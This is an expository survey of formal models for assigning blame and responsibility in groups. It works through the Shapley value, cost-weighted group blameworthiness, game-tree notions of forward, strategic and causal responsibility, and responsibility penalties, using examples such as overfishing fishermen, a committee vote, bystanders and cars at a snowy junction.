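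One fisherman's choice makes a difference only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives each of the other 99 an independent 20% chance of overfishing. The probability that exactly nine do is about 0.0017, so his degree of blameworthiness is at most 0.0017, even if he would have lost nothing by holding back. If all 100 reason alike, their scores add up to no more than 0.17 for an outcome that each of them thought almost certain. Judging him by the beliefs he ought to have had doesn't raise his score, because his prediction was correct.

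### What coordination would have cost

Friedenberg and Halpern respond by scoring the group first, based on what it would have cost the fishermen to coordinate. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit on catches, or installed sensors to monitor each boat. The score depends on whether they could have done these things and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to. A full model of every such scheme would be far too complicated, so the definition leaves out the details and attaches a cost directly to each epistemic state that a scheme could have produced.

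For a group G, let E be the epistemic state that describes the situation without any coordination, and let E′ be one that G could have brought about. Then

$$\text{blameworthiness}_N(G)=\max_{E'}\ \delta(E,E')\times\frac{N-\max(c(G,E')-c(G,E),\,0)}{N}$$

δ(E, E′) is how much less likely the outcome is under E′ than under E, or 0 if it is no less likely. The cost c(G, E) is the cost of the coordination G needs to bring about E, plus the expected cost of what its members then do. The maximum is over every E′ that G could reach at a finite cost. This is the single-agent formula with epistemic states in place of actions, and the two formulas give the same score for a group of one.

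Suppose sensors would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 0.99 to 0.09, at an extra cost of 300, and let N be 1,000. The fishermen's group score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If no two of them spoke the same language and coordination would have cost 950, the score would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. So the definition assigns substantial blame to a village that could easily have organized itself and very little to one that could not.

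Friedenberg and Halpern also require *monotonicity*, meaning that adding members to a group must never lower its score. They reason that a larger group can do anything a smaller group within it could have done. Monotonicity guarantees that no individual's share of the blame is negative. But the formula doesn't guarantee monotonicity by itself, because a larger group's costs include those of its extra members. If ten rich fishermen could pay for sensors that restrain everyone, the ten would bear only the price of the sensors, while the whole village would also bear the other ninety's lost income. Whoever chooses the cost function must therefore ensure that the village doesn't score lower than the ten.

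### Three axioms that leave only one rule

A score for each group still has to be turned into a score for each person. Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for doing this:

- **Fixed total.** The members' shares add up to the score of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the members does not change anyone's share.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If a member adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, that member's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

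The fixed total applies only to the full group. A few fishermen who could not have changed anything by themselves have a group score near 0, but their individual shares can add up to more than that.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. The proof is short for two members, such as the earlier vendor and airline, with scores of 0.6 for the vendor alone, 0.2 for the airline alone and 0.9 for both. The airline adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second. In a second scenario, the airline is paired with an identical firm, and each adds these same amounts. Their total is 0.5, so by symmetry and the fixed total each gets 0.25. Because the airline adds the same amounts in both scenarios, strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives it 0.25 in the original one too. The vendor gets the remaining 0.65.

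*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out the four axioms in Lloyd Shapley's original characterization. Two are the fixed total and symmetry. A third gives nothing to members who never add anything, and the fourth, *linearity*, requires that if we add two sets of group scores together, the shares add up in the same way. Linearity is hard to justify for blame, because the group scores for separate outcomes need not add up to the score for "one or the other". In the snowy-junction example from Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, if both vehicles brake, their degrees of responsibility for passing safely are 0.64 and 0.24, and both are 0 for crashing. Both are also 0 for "crash or pass safely", because one of the two was bound to happen. Young's axioms avoid this problem because they never add sets of scores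 together.

### A committee that rejects a bill it wants

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the definition with a committee of seven. A bill needs four yes votes. Everyone thinks it should pass, but a member may benefit from voting no (to please constituents, say) as long as it passes anyway. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed each of her six colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a total cost of 100n, which would raise each colleague's chance by 5n percentage points. If she was one of them, she could also switch her own vote to yes for another 2,000.

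Given her beliefs, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing. If all seven members had applied pressure, each colleague's chance of voting yes would have been 95% and the bill's chance of passing would have been 0.998, an improvement of about 0.453. The pressure would have cost 700. Friedenberg and Halpern do not state the value of N, but N = 5,000 reproduces all their scores. With that value, the discount is 0.86 and the group's score is 0.390.

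Member 1's own share is 0.073. Member 2 had the same beliefs, except that switching her vote would have cost her only 500, and her share is 0.120. The group's score is still 0.390 because the best plan for all seven is to apply pressure and leave her vote alone, so the price of her vote doesn't matter to it. To see why her share is larger, we can recalculate what each woman adds when she joins a group of colleagues, again with N = 5,000:

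| Colleagues already in the group | Member 1 adds | Member 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.120 |

In small groups, pressure alone achieves little, and the best plan is to switch a vote. Member 2 can do that more easily than the other woman, so she adds more to the group's blame. Once four colleagues have joined, pressure is the better plan and the two women add the same amount.

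Member 5 had the same options as member 1 but thought each colleague had only a 40% chance of voting yes. The group's score rises to 0.560 and her share to 0.125, because pressure could have achieved more. But if she had put her colleagues' chances at 10%, the group's score would have been about 0.26, because even full pressure would probably have failed.

The group's score and a member's share can move in opposite directions, as member 3's case shows. She thought pressure would be less effective, raising each chance by 3n points instead of 5n. The group's score falls to 0.317, but her share is 0.079, slightly more than member 1's, because her own vote makes more difference when pressure is weaker.

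### How member 1 divides the rest of the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern report only each member's own share of the blame, calculated from her own beliefs. If she sees the other six members as alike, their axioms also imply that those six have equal shares. Member 1's colleagues together carry 0.390 − 0.073 = 0.317, or 81% of the blame. Each of them therefore carries about 0.053, less than her own 0.073. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other members.

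| Whose beliefs | Group's score | Her own share | Each colleague's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.390 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Member 2 | 0.390 | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| Member 3 | 0.317 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Member 4 (pressure costs 150n) | 0.361 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| Member 5 | 0.560 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Member 6 (voted yes) | 0.157 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

So member 1's beliefs give her no reason to blame any one colleague more than herself, even though her colleagues together deserve most of the blame. She could still sincerely say that the committee failed. The same is true of every member who voted no.

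The assumption that she sees her colleagues as alike holds before the vote, since each has the same chance of voting yes, responds to pressure in the same way and adds the same amount to it. But in her model, she can decide to switch her own vote, whereas her colleagues' votes are probabilities that pressure can raise. Member 6, who had already voted yes and had nothing to switch, gets the same share as everyone else. The extra blame that the others assign to themselves therefore comes from the option of switching their own votes. Giving each colleague the same option would not make the shares equal, because switching a vote that is already 60% likely to be a yes achieves less than switching member 1's certain no.

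The assumption fails once she sees how people voted. Suppose members 6 and 7 voted yes and the other five voted no, and that we ignore costs and consider only which votes needed to change. Any two of the five could have saved the bill by switching, so each of the five gets 0.2 of the blame and members 6 and 7 get none. Member 1 now has four possible targets instead of six, but none of them has a larger share than she does.

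The totals in the table also differ from row to row. Shares add up to a fixed total only when everyone uses the same beliefs, costs and N. Seven members can each apply the definition correctly to their own beliefs and still disagree on how much blame there is to divide.

### Blame that may not divide

The fixed-total axiom assumes that the members of a blameworthy group deserve all of its blame between them. D. E. Cooper, in *Collective Responsibility* (1968), argues that this is sometimes false. A stamp collection is old because its stamps are old, but a stew can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is. Cooper thinks blame sometimes works like the stew, and his example is a tennis club that has to close. The committee tried hard, members paid their subscriptions promptly, and people stopped coming to the social events only because those were always miserable. We can blame the club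 for lacking team spirit, because most clubs manage better, even though nobody in it did less than we could expect of them.

Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that Cooper would apparently reject their axiom. But his example challenges an earlier part of their definition, the idea that a group is to blame only for what it could have prevented. Cooper denies that the club could have avoided closing in any sense that matters, because it would have survived only if its members had been different people. If so, the members had no scheme available for preventing the closure, and the group's score is 0. The individual shares are then also 0, so they add up to the total as the axiom requires.

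To test the axiom itself, we need a case where the club's members could have done something to save it. Suppose the 30 members could have hired an organizer to run better events, which gives them a group score of 0.6. If they are all alike, each one's share is 0.02. Cooper could still reply that no member fell below the standard for an individual, so nobody deserves even 0.02. I find this persuasive about censure, since it might be nobody's job to suggest an organizer. But the definition calculates how much each member could have contributed to saving the club, and I find the reply less persuasive against 0.02 as a measure of that.

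R. S. Downie replied to Cooper in 1969 in a paper also called *Collective Responsibility*. He accepted that, in one sense, we cannot analyse a collective's responsibility in terms of its members, but he denied that this is moral responsibility. Cooper answered in *Collective Responsibility—Again* that he had attacked only the view that we hold people responsible for the kinds of thing that blame can deter, and had never meant to separate responsibility from blameworthiness.

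Some recent formal work reaches a result like Cooper's without talking about team spirit. In an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories kill the fish in a river, and none of them is responsible because none could have prevented it alone. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a salsa team whose three members are in the same position when the judges disqualify it. Both papers call this a *responsibility gap*. Unlike Cooper, they treat it as a flaw in the group's decision procedure and look for procedures that avoid it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* proves that when everyone has perfect information, a procedure avoids the gap only if it amounts to an elected dictatorship. To share power and still hold somebody to account, a group therefore needs either a weaker test of responsibility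 or a rule such as the Shapley value, which can assign blame to people who could not have prevented the outcome alone.

### Whether larger contributors deserve more blame

Qi and colleagues object that under the Shapley value, an agent who contributes more to a task may get more of the blame when it fails, which can seem unfair in a collaboration. This happens at the snowy junction, where neither vehicle braked but the first gets more of the blame because braking would have given it a 0.8 chance of stopping, compared with 0.4 for the second.

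Whether this is unfair depends on what "contributes more" means. At the junction, the first vehicle had more power to prevent the crash and did not use it, so blaming it more seems reasonable. The objection is stronger when the agent with the most power has done nothing wrong. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a crash at an intersection. One driver ran a stop sign but by then could not avoid the collision. The other obeyed every rule but would probably have cleared the intersection in time if he had been speeding. A rule based only on who could have changed the result assigns more blame to the second driver.

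Qi and colleagues prefer to judge an agent by the beliefs it ought to have had, which Friedenberg and Halpern's definition already allows. But better beliefs would not excuse the careful driver, because speeding would still have saved him. To excuse him, we would have to assign a very high cost to breaking the law or exclude it from the alternatives. Neither step follows from the Shapley value or its axioms.

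### Five rules compared

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four other rules for agents who work together through a series of decisions. Each agent has a *policy*, which specifies how it chooses actions in every situation. The loss to divide is the gap between the best expected result the team could have achieved and the expected result of its actual policies. For any group of agents, we can also calculate how much its members could have improved the expected result if everyone else had kept to their policies. All five rules start from these amounts.

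| Rule | An agent's blame | Total never exceeds the loss | Total always equals the loss | Never higher for a better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What the agent could have improved alone | No | No | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | The largest total for which no group bears more than it could have improved | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | The average amount the agent adds over all orders of joining | Yes | Yes | No |
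| Banzhaf index | The average amount the agent adds over all groups it could join | No | No | No |
| Average participation | An equal share of what each of its groups could have improved, scaled down | Yes | No | Only if the same agents still matter |

Average participation, their own proposal, assigns no blame to agents who make no difference to any group. The other agents in each group share that group's blame equally. The total blame is the average, over all possible groups, of how much each group could have improved the outcome.

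The rules differ most when success takes several agents. In one of their simulations, four agents with different weights all choose the wrong action, and the team succeeds only if enough weight moves to the right one. The weights and thresholds they give imply these totals, as multiples of the loss:

| Fewest agents who could fix the result | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
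|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

If any agent could have fixed the result alone, marginal contribution assigns each of them blame for the whole loss. If two or more were needed, it assigns no blame to anyone, which is the responsibility gap again. Average participation avoids both extremes here, but it assigns the fishermen almost no blame. Suppose all 100 overfish and restraint requires no sacrifice. The fish survive only if at least 91 stop, and hardly any of the possible groups are that large. Average participation therefore assigns all the fishermen together about two billionths of a billionth of the loss, which is almost as little as under marginal contribution. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1/100 of the loss.

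The Shapley value has a different weakness, in that it can give an agent more blame for choosing a better policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues found this in a simulation where one agent steers through a grid of hazards and a second can override it at a penalty. The second agent does best when it models the first agent's behavior accurately, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index can both give it less blame when its model is less accurate.

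An invented example shows how this can happen. A vendor is careless, and an airline must decide whether to trust the vendor's software or run a manual backup. The table gives the joint result of each choice.

| | Vendor careless (what happened) | Vendor careful | Airline's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline trusts the software | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Airline runs a manual backup | 3 | 4 | 3 |

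The backup is the better choice when the vendor is careless, but choosing it makes the airline's share of the blame six times larger. This is because the Shapley value also includes the order in which the vendor reforms first, and in that order the backup keeps the result at 4 when it could have been 10.

Any rule that fixes this must give up another property. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can at once keep the total blame fixed, treat equal agents equally, give no blame to agents who make no difference, and guarantee that a better policy never brings an agent more blame. A court dividing a bill will probably want to keep the fixed total, while a manager who mainly wants people to perform well has reason to drop it.

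### When the judge does not know the policies

So far the judge has known every agent's policy. If the judge has only a record of some of the agents' actions, many policies may be consistent with it. In simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that calculating the Shapley value from the best estimate of the policies typically gives an agent too much blame, and that the excess grows with uncertainty about the policies.

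They test two more cautious approaches. In the first, the judge assumes whichever plausible set of policies would have produced the best result. The total blame can then never exceed the true loss, but one agent may still get more than its true share. In the second, the judge assigns each agent the lowest blame it could deserve under any plausible set of policies. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

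The second approach protects everyone from excessive blame, but it can leave most of the loss unassigned. Suppose a judge has two plausible accounts of what a vendor and an airline did. The vendor's share is 0.6 and the airline's 0.1 on the first account, and the reverse on the second. The approach assigns each party its lowest share, 0.1, which leaves 0.5 of the total 0.7 unassigned. Averaging the accounts would preserve the total by giving each party 0.35, but whichever account is true, one party would then bear 3.5 times its correct share. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that assigning too little blame also does harm, because agents who expect lighter penalties have less reason to behave well.

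Changing the sharing rule does not remove this trade-off. In the simulations, the cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have given with full knowledge, but the Shapley value assigned more of the loss.

Knowing the policies would not remove all the uncertainty either. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by the same researchers, explains that when chance plays a part, several causal models can fit the same probabilities but differ on what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The definition of a cause also matters. The paper identifies two defects in the standard definitions, and correcting them in simulations of a card game changed the agents' degrees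 of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on how responsibility was measured.

Later research often applies the Shapley value to a narrower question. When one agent's action affects the result through the reactions of others, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides that effect among the agents who reacted. To calculate a group's effect, the method lets only the group's members respond to a change in the action and holds everyone else to what they actually did. A fixed total is easier to accept here than in Cooper's tennis club, because the effect being divided is definite and nobody has to decide whether the agents deserve censure.

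Researchers also use the Shapley value to find which of several cooperating language models caused a failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines it with causal inference, because language models asked to identify the culprit had low accuracy and often confused symptoms with causes. But *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the amounts for each group are hard to measure. The usual method is to change part of the system, run it again and compare the results. Because each agent works from messages it received from others, its apparent contribution depends on how the team passes work along, as well as on how consistently an evaluator scores the results.

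## Allocating responsibility when agents act over time

The Shapley value averages over every order in which a group's members could join. In a real failure, however, people act in one order, and each person's power to prevent the outcome depends on what the others have already done and how much of it that person can see. Baier and colleagues model those earlier actions and what each person can see of them, then apply the Shapley value as the last step.

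### Power over the game and power during the play

The model is a *game tree* that starts at a single point and branches wherever a player makes a choice or a chance event occurs. A *play* is one path through the tree, and a label at its end shows whether the bad outcome occurred. *Information sets* group the points that a player cannot tell apart. Players remember what they have seen and done, and those who form a group pool their knowledge.

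A group can then be responsible in three ways:

- **Forward responsibility.** At the start of the game, the group has a joint strategy that prevents the outcome whatever everyone else does.
- **Strategic backward responsibility.** At some point in the play that occurred, the group could have adopted a joint strategy that was certain to prevent the outcome, given what its members knew at that point.
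- **Causal backward responsibility.** The group could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, if everyone else had kept to their actual strategies and chance had turned out the same way.

In each case the group must be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it has the same power.

Suppose two players choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. The first picks heads and the second picks tails. Only the pair has forward or strategic responsibility, because together they could have agreed on a side, while neither player could guarantee a match alone. But each player has causal responsibility, because either could have prevented the mismatch by switching.

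To get individual shares, Baier and colleagues give a group the value 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and then calculate each agent's Shapley value. Each of the ten marksmen gets a forward share and a strategic share of 1/10, because only the whole squad could be certain of sparing the prisoner, but the marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility.

The shares can be the same even when the notions differ. In the coin game, each player's share is 1/2 under all three notions, although either player could have prevented the mismatch alone under the causal notion, and only both together could have under the other two. Dividing 1 by the size of the smallest responsible group, in the style of Chockler and Halpern, would distinguish these cases, giving each player 1 under the causal notion and 1/2 under the others. However, it would ignore how many responsible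 groups a player belongs to, which is why Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value. They warn against comparing its shares across games or notions.

### Four bystanders and three victims

A car accident leaves three people needing immediate first aid. Four bystanders arrive one at a time, and each can see who is already getting help. Each can save one victim or walk on. The bad outcome is that at least one victim dies.

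Any three bystanders could guarantee that everyone survives, and no two could. Each bystander's forward share is therefore 1/4, whatever happens later.

Suppose bystanders 1 and 3 help, while 2 and 4 walk on. Baier and colleagues give bystander 4 all of the strategic responsibility, because she could see that one victim was left and that nobody else was coming. This looks like a slip, because when bystander 2 arrived, one victim already had help, and bystanders 2 and 3 could together have saved the other two whatever bystander 4 did. They are therefore also a responsible group under the definition. If both groups are counted, bystander 4's share is 2/3, and bystanders 2 and 3 have 1/6 each.

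Bystander 3 helped, so it is strange that he has any share of the responsibility. He has one because bystander 2 could not have guaranteed the rescue without him. The strategic notion measures who had the power to guarantee the outcome, so it can assign a share to someone who used that power properly. For deciding whom to criticize, the answer Baier and colleagues gave is better than the one their definition implies.

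The causal shares are different again. Bystanders 2 and 4 have 1/2 each, since either could have saved the last victim if everyone else would have acted the same way regardless. Bystander 2's causal share is three times its strategic value because the causal calculation takes it as given that bystander 3 was going to help, which bystander 2 couldn't have known.

Now suppose only bystander 1 helps. Baier and colleagues consider two versions of what the others would have done. In one, they would have walked on no matter what. In the other, bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had, so bystander 3 could have saved both remaining victims by helping.

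| What happened | Notion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any play | Forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 help | Strategic | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 help | Causal, nobody influences anyone | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only 1 helps | Strategic | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only 1 helps | Causal, nobody influences anyone | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only 1 helps | Causal, 4 would have followed 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

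A judge needs only the rules of the game to calculate the forward shares of responsibility. The strategic shares also require a record of the play and of what each person could see. For the causal shares, the judge must know what people would have done in situations that never arose.

The last two rows of the table describe the same events. Bystander 4 can therefore halve her causal share, from 1/3 to 1/6, by claiming that she would have helped if bystander 3 had. The claim also doubles bystander 3's share, and nobody can check it against the record, because bystander 3 walked on. A judge who distrusts such claims has a reason to use the strategic notion, even though it assigns some responsibility to a person who helped when others did not.

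### The link between forward and strategic responsibility

Baier and colleagues prove that a group is forward responsible exactly when, for every play that ends badly, it contains a group strategically responsible for that play, and no smaller group within it meets this condition. One direction is easy to prove, because a group that can guarantee safety from the start has that power at the beginning of every bad play.

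The proof of the other direction uses the earliest point in each bad play at which the group had a strategy that guaranteed safety. Because nobody forgets anything, these strategies never conflict, so the group can combine them into a single plan that works from the start.

The proof also requires the members to pool their knowledge. Suppose one engineer can see which of two faults has occurred, but a second engineer, who can't, must choose the repair. Each fault has a repair that would work, but if the engineers can't communicate, they have no plan that covers both faults. After each failure, it therefore looks as though they could have prevented it, even though they could not have guaranteed this in advance.

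The theorem confirms the correction to the bystanders' strategic shares. Bystanders 1, 2 and 3 are forward responsible, so some group among them must be strategically responsible after every bad play. If bystander 4 were the only one responsible after the play in which 1 and 3 help, there would be no such group.

It also connects planning with investigation. Before an accident, a safety engineer can work out which groups are forward responsible. Each of these groups will include people with strategic responsibility whatever form the accident takes, but the engineer cannot tell in advance which members they will be.

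### How hard the calculations are

A computer can check whether a given group is responsible, under any of the three notions, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. It treats the situation as a game between the group and everyone else, in which the group wins if it prevents the outcome, and checks whether the group can guarantee a win.

Individual shares are harder to calculate, because a player may belong to a very large number of groups. Deciding whether a player has any share is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may be slow. Here, a solution is a responsible group that includes the player. Calculating the exact share is in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that can be checked quickly.

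Baier and colleagues present this as an advantage over Halpern's modified causal test, which belongs to a harder class than NP. But the comparison partly reflects how the two models store information. A causal model with 30 yes-or-no variables needs 30 equations, while the same model written as a game tree has more than a billion end points. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of that tree may still be far too slow to use.

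### Suzy, Billy and the two assassins

Baier and colleagues show that we can turn any causal model into a game tree, where causal backward responsibility matches the but-for test exactly. When Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and it breaks, neither throw is a but-for cause, but the two together are. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that each child has a causal share of 1/2 if they are the only players. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, by contrast, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

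Baier and colleagues think equal shares are better because they want to compare what happened only with alternatives that people could have chosen. For the same reason, they would hold both assassins in their example responsible, since each fires without knowing about the other.

One can build a reply from Halpern's earlier work with Pearl and others. Chockler and Halpern include the "rock hits" variables to distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together, which matters for determining what broke the bottle. Blame is a separate matter, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score gives both assassins the maximum blameworthiness, before any discount for cost, because each thought that not shooting would save the victim.

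This reply depends on neither assassin being certain that the other would fire. If both had been certain, neither would have expected to save the victim by holding back, and both would have a blameworthiness of 0, as in Beckers's firing squad. Baier and colleagues would still assign each of them 1/2. Halpern would need to score the pair as a group, as he and Friedenberg later did, to get a similar answer.

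The game model has its own difficulties, because a person's causal share can depend on what they were disposed to do. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle, and an hour later Billy throws a rock at the pieces. He would have thrown it at the bottle if it had still been whole. Suzy's throw is still not a but-for cause of the bottle being broken at the end of the day, because Billy would have broken it. So the two children again form the smallest group that could have saved it, and Billy's causal share is 1/2 even though his rock broke nothing. If he had planned to throw only if Suzy threw first, his share would be 0 and hers would be 1, although the events would look the same. Billy's disposition may be relevant to his character, but it is a poor reason to charge him for half the damage.

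Including people's plans in a model sometimes helps. Baier and colleagues describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a client's coffee. An assassin, an old friend of the bodyguard, sees this and adds poison, knowing that it will do no harm and will make the bodyguard look important. Under Halpern's test, the antidote is a cause of the client's survival, because the client would have died if we removed the antidote and held the poison fixed. In the game model, the bodyguard alone is not responsible for the survival, because the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. This seems right, since the client was never in danger.

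### A logic for the power to prevent

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use a similar idea in a formal logic. A group is *blameworthy* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy that would have prevented it. In their games, everyone acts once, at the same time. In one example, a man leaves a gun unlocked and a child accidentally shoots and kills another child. The man is blameworthy because hiding the gun would have prevented the death, even though leaving it out did not make the death certain.

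Naumov and Tao's main result is a set of axioms from which one can derive every general truth about this kind of blame and no falsehoods. Under one axiom, the empty group is never blameworthy, because it cannot prevent anything. Under another, a blameworthy group stays blameworthy when more people are added. Naumov and Tao do not require the group to be minimal, so the gun owner and a stranger would be blameworthy as a pair. Baier and colleagues do require minimality, which excludes the stranger.

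Under a third axiom, which Naumov and Tao call *Fairness*, a group that is blameworthy for an outcome in one play is blameworthy in every play where that outcome occurs. This follows from the definition, because whether a group had a preventive strategy depends on the rules of the game and not on what anyone did. A judge therefore doesn't need to know who did what, which avoids much of the causal ambiguity in a dispute. But a group can then be blameworthy after doing something that would usually have prevented the outcome, if another strategy was certain to prevent it.

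The original logic does not measure how blameworthy a group is. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) adds degrees of blameworthiness based on the sacrifice it would have taken to prevent the outcome, following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's use of cost. These degrees still apply to groups, so dividing blame among individuals requires another rule.

### What people who never acted would have done

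To apply the causal notion, a judge must know everyone's strategy, including what each person would have done in situations that never arose. A judge could instead rely on the record for people who acted and make an assumption about everyone else. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) studies two such assumptions, taken from earlier work on finding faults in software.

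The method starts with a run of a system that ended in failure. To test a group, it lets the group's members choose freely and makes everyone else who acted during the run repeat what they did. Changing the group's choices may lead to points that the actual run never reached. The *optimistic* assumption is that whoever controls those points helps to avoid the failure, and the *pessimistic* assumption is that they try to cause it.

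Suppose a vendor releases a faulty update without sending it to an outside tester, who could have caught the fault or let it through. Under the optimistic assumption that the tester would have caught it, the vendor alone could have prevented the failure and has all the responsibility. Under the pessimistic assumption that the tester would have let it through, preventing the failure would have required both of them to act differently, so each has half the responsibility. The tester's share is hard to defend because the tester never received the update.

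Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the optimistic assumption, where only points on the actual run can have positive responsibility. The optimistic assumption also makes responsibility easier to calculate. If the aim is to avoid a failure state or reach a desired one, a computer can calculate the optimistic shares in polynomial time. The pessimistic calculation is #P-complete.

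The optimistic assumption can be worse, though, for dividing blame among people. An example is the accident in which only bystander 1 helped, when all the points that a bystander controls are treated as belonging to one agent. If bystander 1 had walked on, the play would have moved to points that nobody actually reached, and under the optimistic assumption, the other three would have saved everyone there. Bystander 1 could therefore have "prevented" the deaths by not helping. Bystanders 2 and 3 could have prevented them by helping, but bystander 4 could not, because by then two victims still needed help. The first three bystanders therefore get 1/3 each and bystander 4 gets 0, despite walking past two dying people. On the pessimistic assumption, bystanders 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 each and bystander 1 gets 0, the same as their strategic shares.

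The optimistic result makes more sense in debugging, where an engineer wants to know at which points in a failed run the failure could still have been avoided, not whether anyone deserves blame. In one case study, Baier, Klatt and colleagues used their tool to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

### Two cars on a snowy road

So far, responsibility has been something that a judge calculates afterwards. If agents expect to pay for it, the calculation also affects what they do. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib subtract a penalty for responsibility from each agent's expected reward:

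$$\text{utility}_i=\text{expected reward}_i-\lambda\times\text{responsibility}_i$$

λ is the price of one unit of responsibility. They measure responsibility by fixing the actual strategies of some of the agents and letting everyone else do their best to prevent the bad outcome. The value of the group whose strategies are fixed is the probability of the bad outcome that remains, and the Shapley value divides this among the agents. This is another optimistic assumption about outsiders.

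At the snowy junction, the cars crash if neither stops, and braking fails with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. When neither brakes, the definition gives car 1 a responsibility of 0.64 and car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. It also covers the other combinations. If only car 1 brakes, for example, the chance of a crash is 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both had braked. Car 2's decision not to brake adds 0.08 whether we fix its strategy before or after car 1's, so its responsibility is 0.08. Car 1 has none because it is already doing everything it can to avoid a crash.

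| Who brakes | Chance of a crash | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only car 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only car 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Each car's responsibility for not braking is lower when the other car brakes. Car 2's responsibility falls from 0.24 to 0.08 when car 1 brakes, even though car 2 does nothing differently.

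To see how this affects behaviour, suppose braking carries a loss of 1, and ignore all other payoffs, including the loss from the crash itself. Mu and Najib do not analyse this version of the game, and the results below are a new calculation from their definition. Each cell lists car 1's loss, then car 2's.

| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | 1, 1 | 1, 0.08λ |
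| Car 1 does not brake | 0.48λ, 1 | 0.64λ, 0.24λ |

If λ is below about 1.56, each car's penalty for not braking is less than 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither brakes and a crash is certain. Once λ passes 1.56, car 1's penalty would exceed 1 if neither braked, so it brakes. Car 2's penalty for not braking is then only 0.08λ, which is less than 1 until λ reaches 12.5. Between these two values, car 1 brakes alone and the chance of a crash is 0.2. Above 12.5, both cars brake and the chance of a crash is 0.12.

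Allowing the cars to brake at random adds no equilibria, except exactly at the two thresholds. Car 2 does not brake alone at any value of λ. It would do so only if λ were at least about 4.17, and at those values car 1 prefers to brake whatever car 2 does.

Having car 1 do all the braking over such a wide range of penalties is efficient, though it may seem unfair. Car 1's brakes are much better, and once it is using them, car 2 can lower the chance of a crash by only another 0.08. If a crash does harm H, in units where the cost of braking is 1, having car 2 brake as well is worthwhile only if 0.08H is more than 1, which again means H must be above 12.5. Setting λ equal to H therefore gives car 2 the right incentive.

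It does not quite do so for car 1. When car 1 starts to brake alone, the chance of a crash falls by 0.8, so its braking is worthwhile once H is above 1.25. But its own responsibility falls by only 0.64. The other 0.16 comes off car 2's responsibility, although car 2 did nothing to earn the reduction. If H and λ are both 1.4, for instance, braking would save car 1 about 0.90 and cost it 1, so it doesn't brake. The expected harm is then 1.4, whereas if car 1 had braked, the cost of braking and the expected harm would total 1.28.

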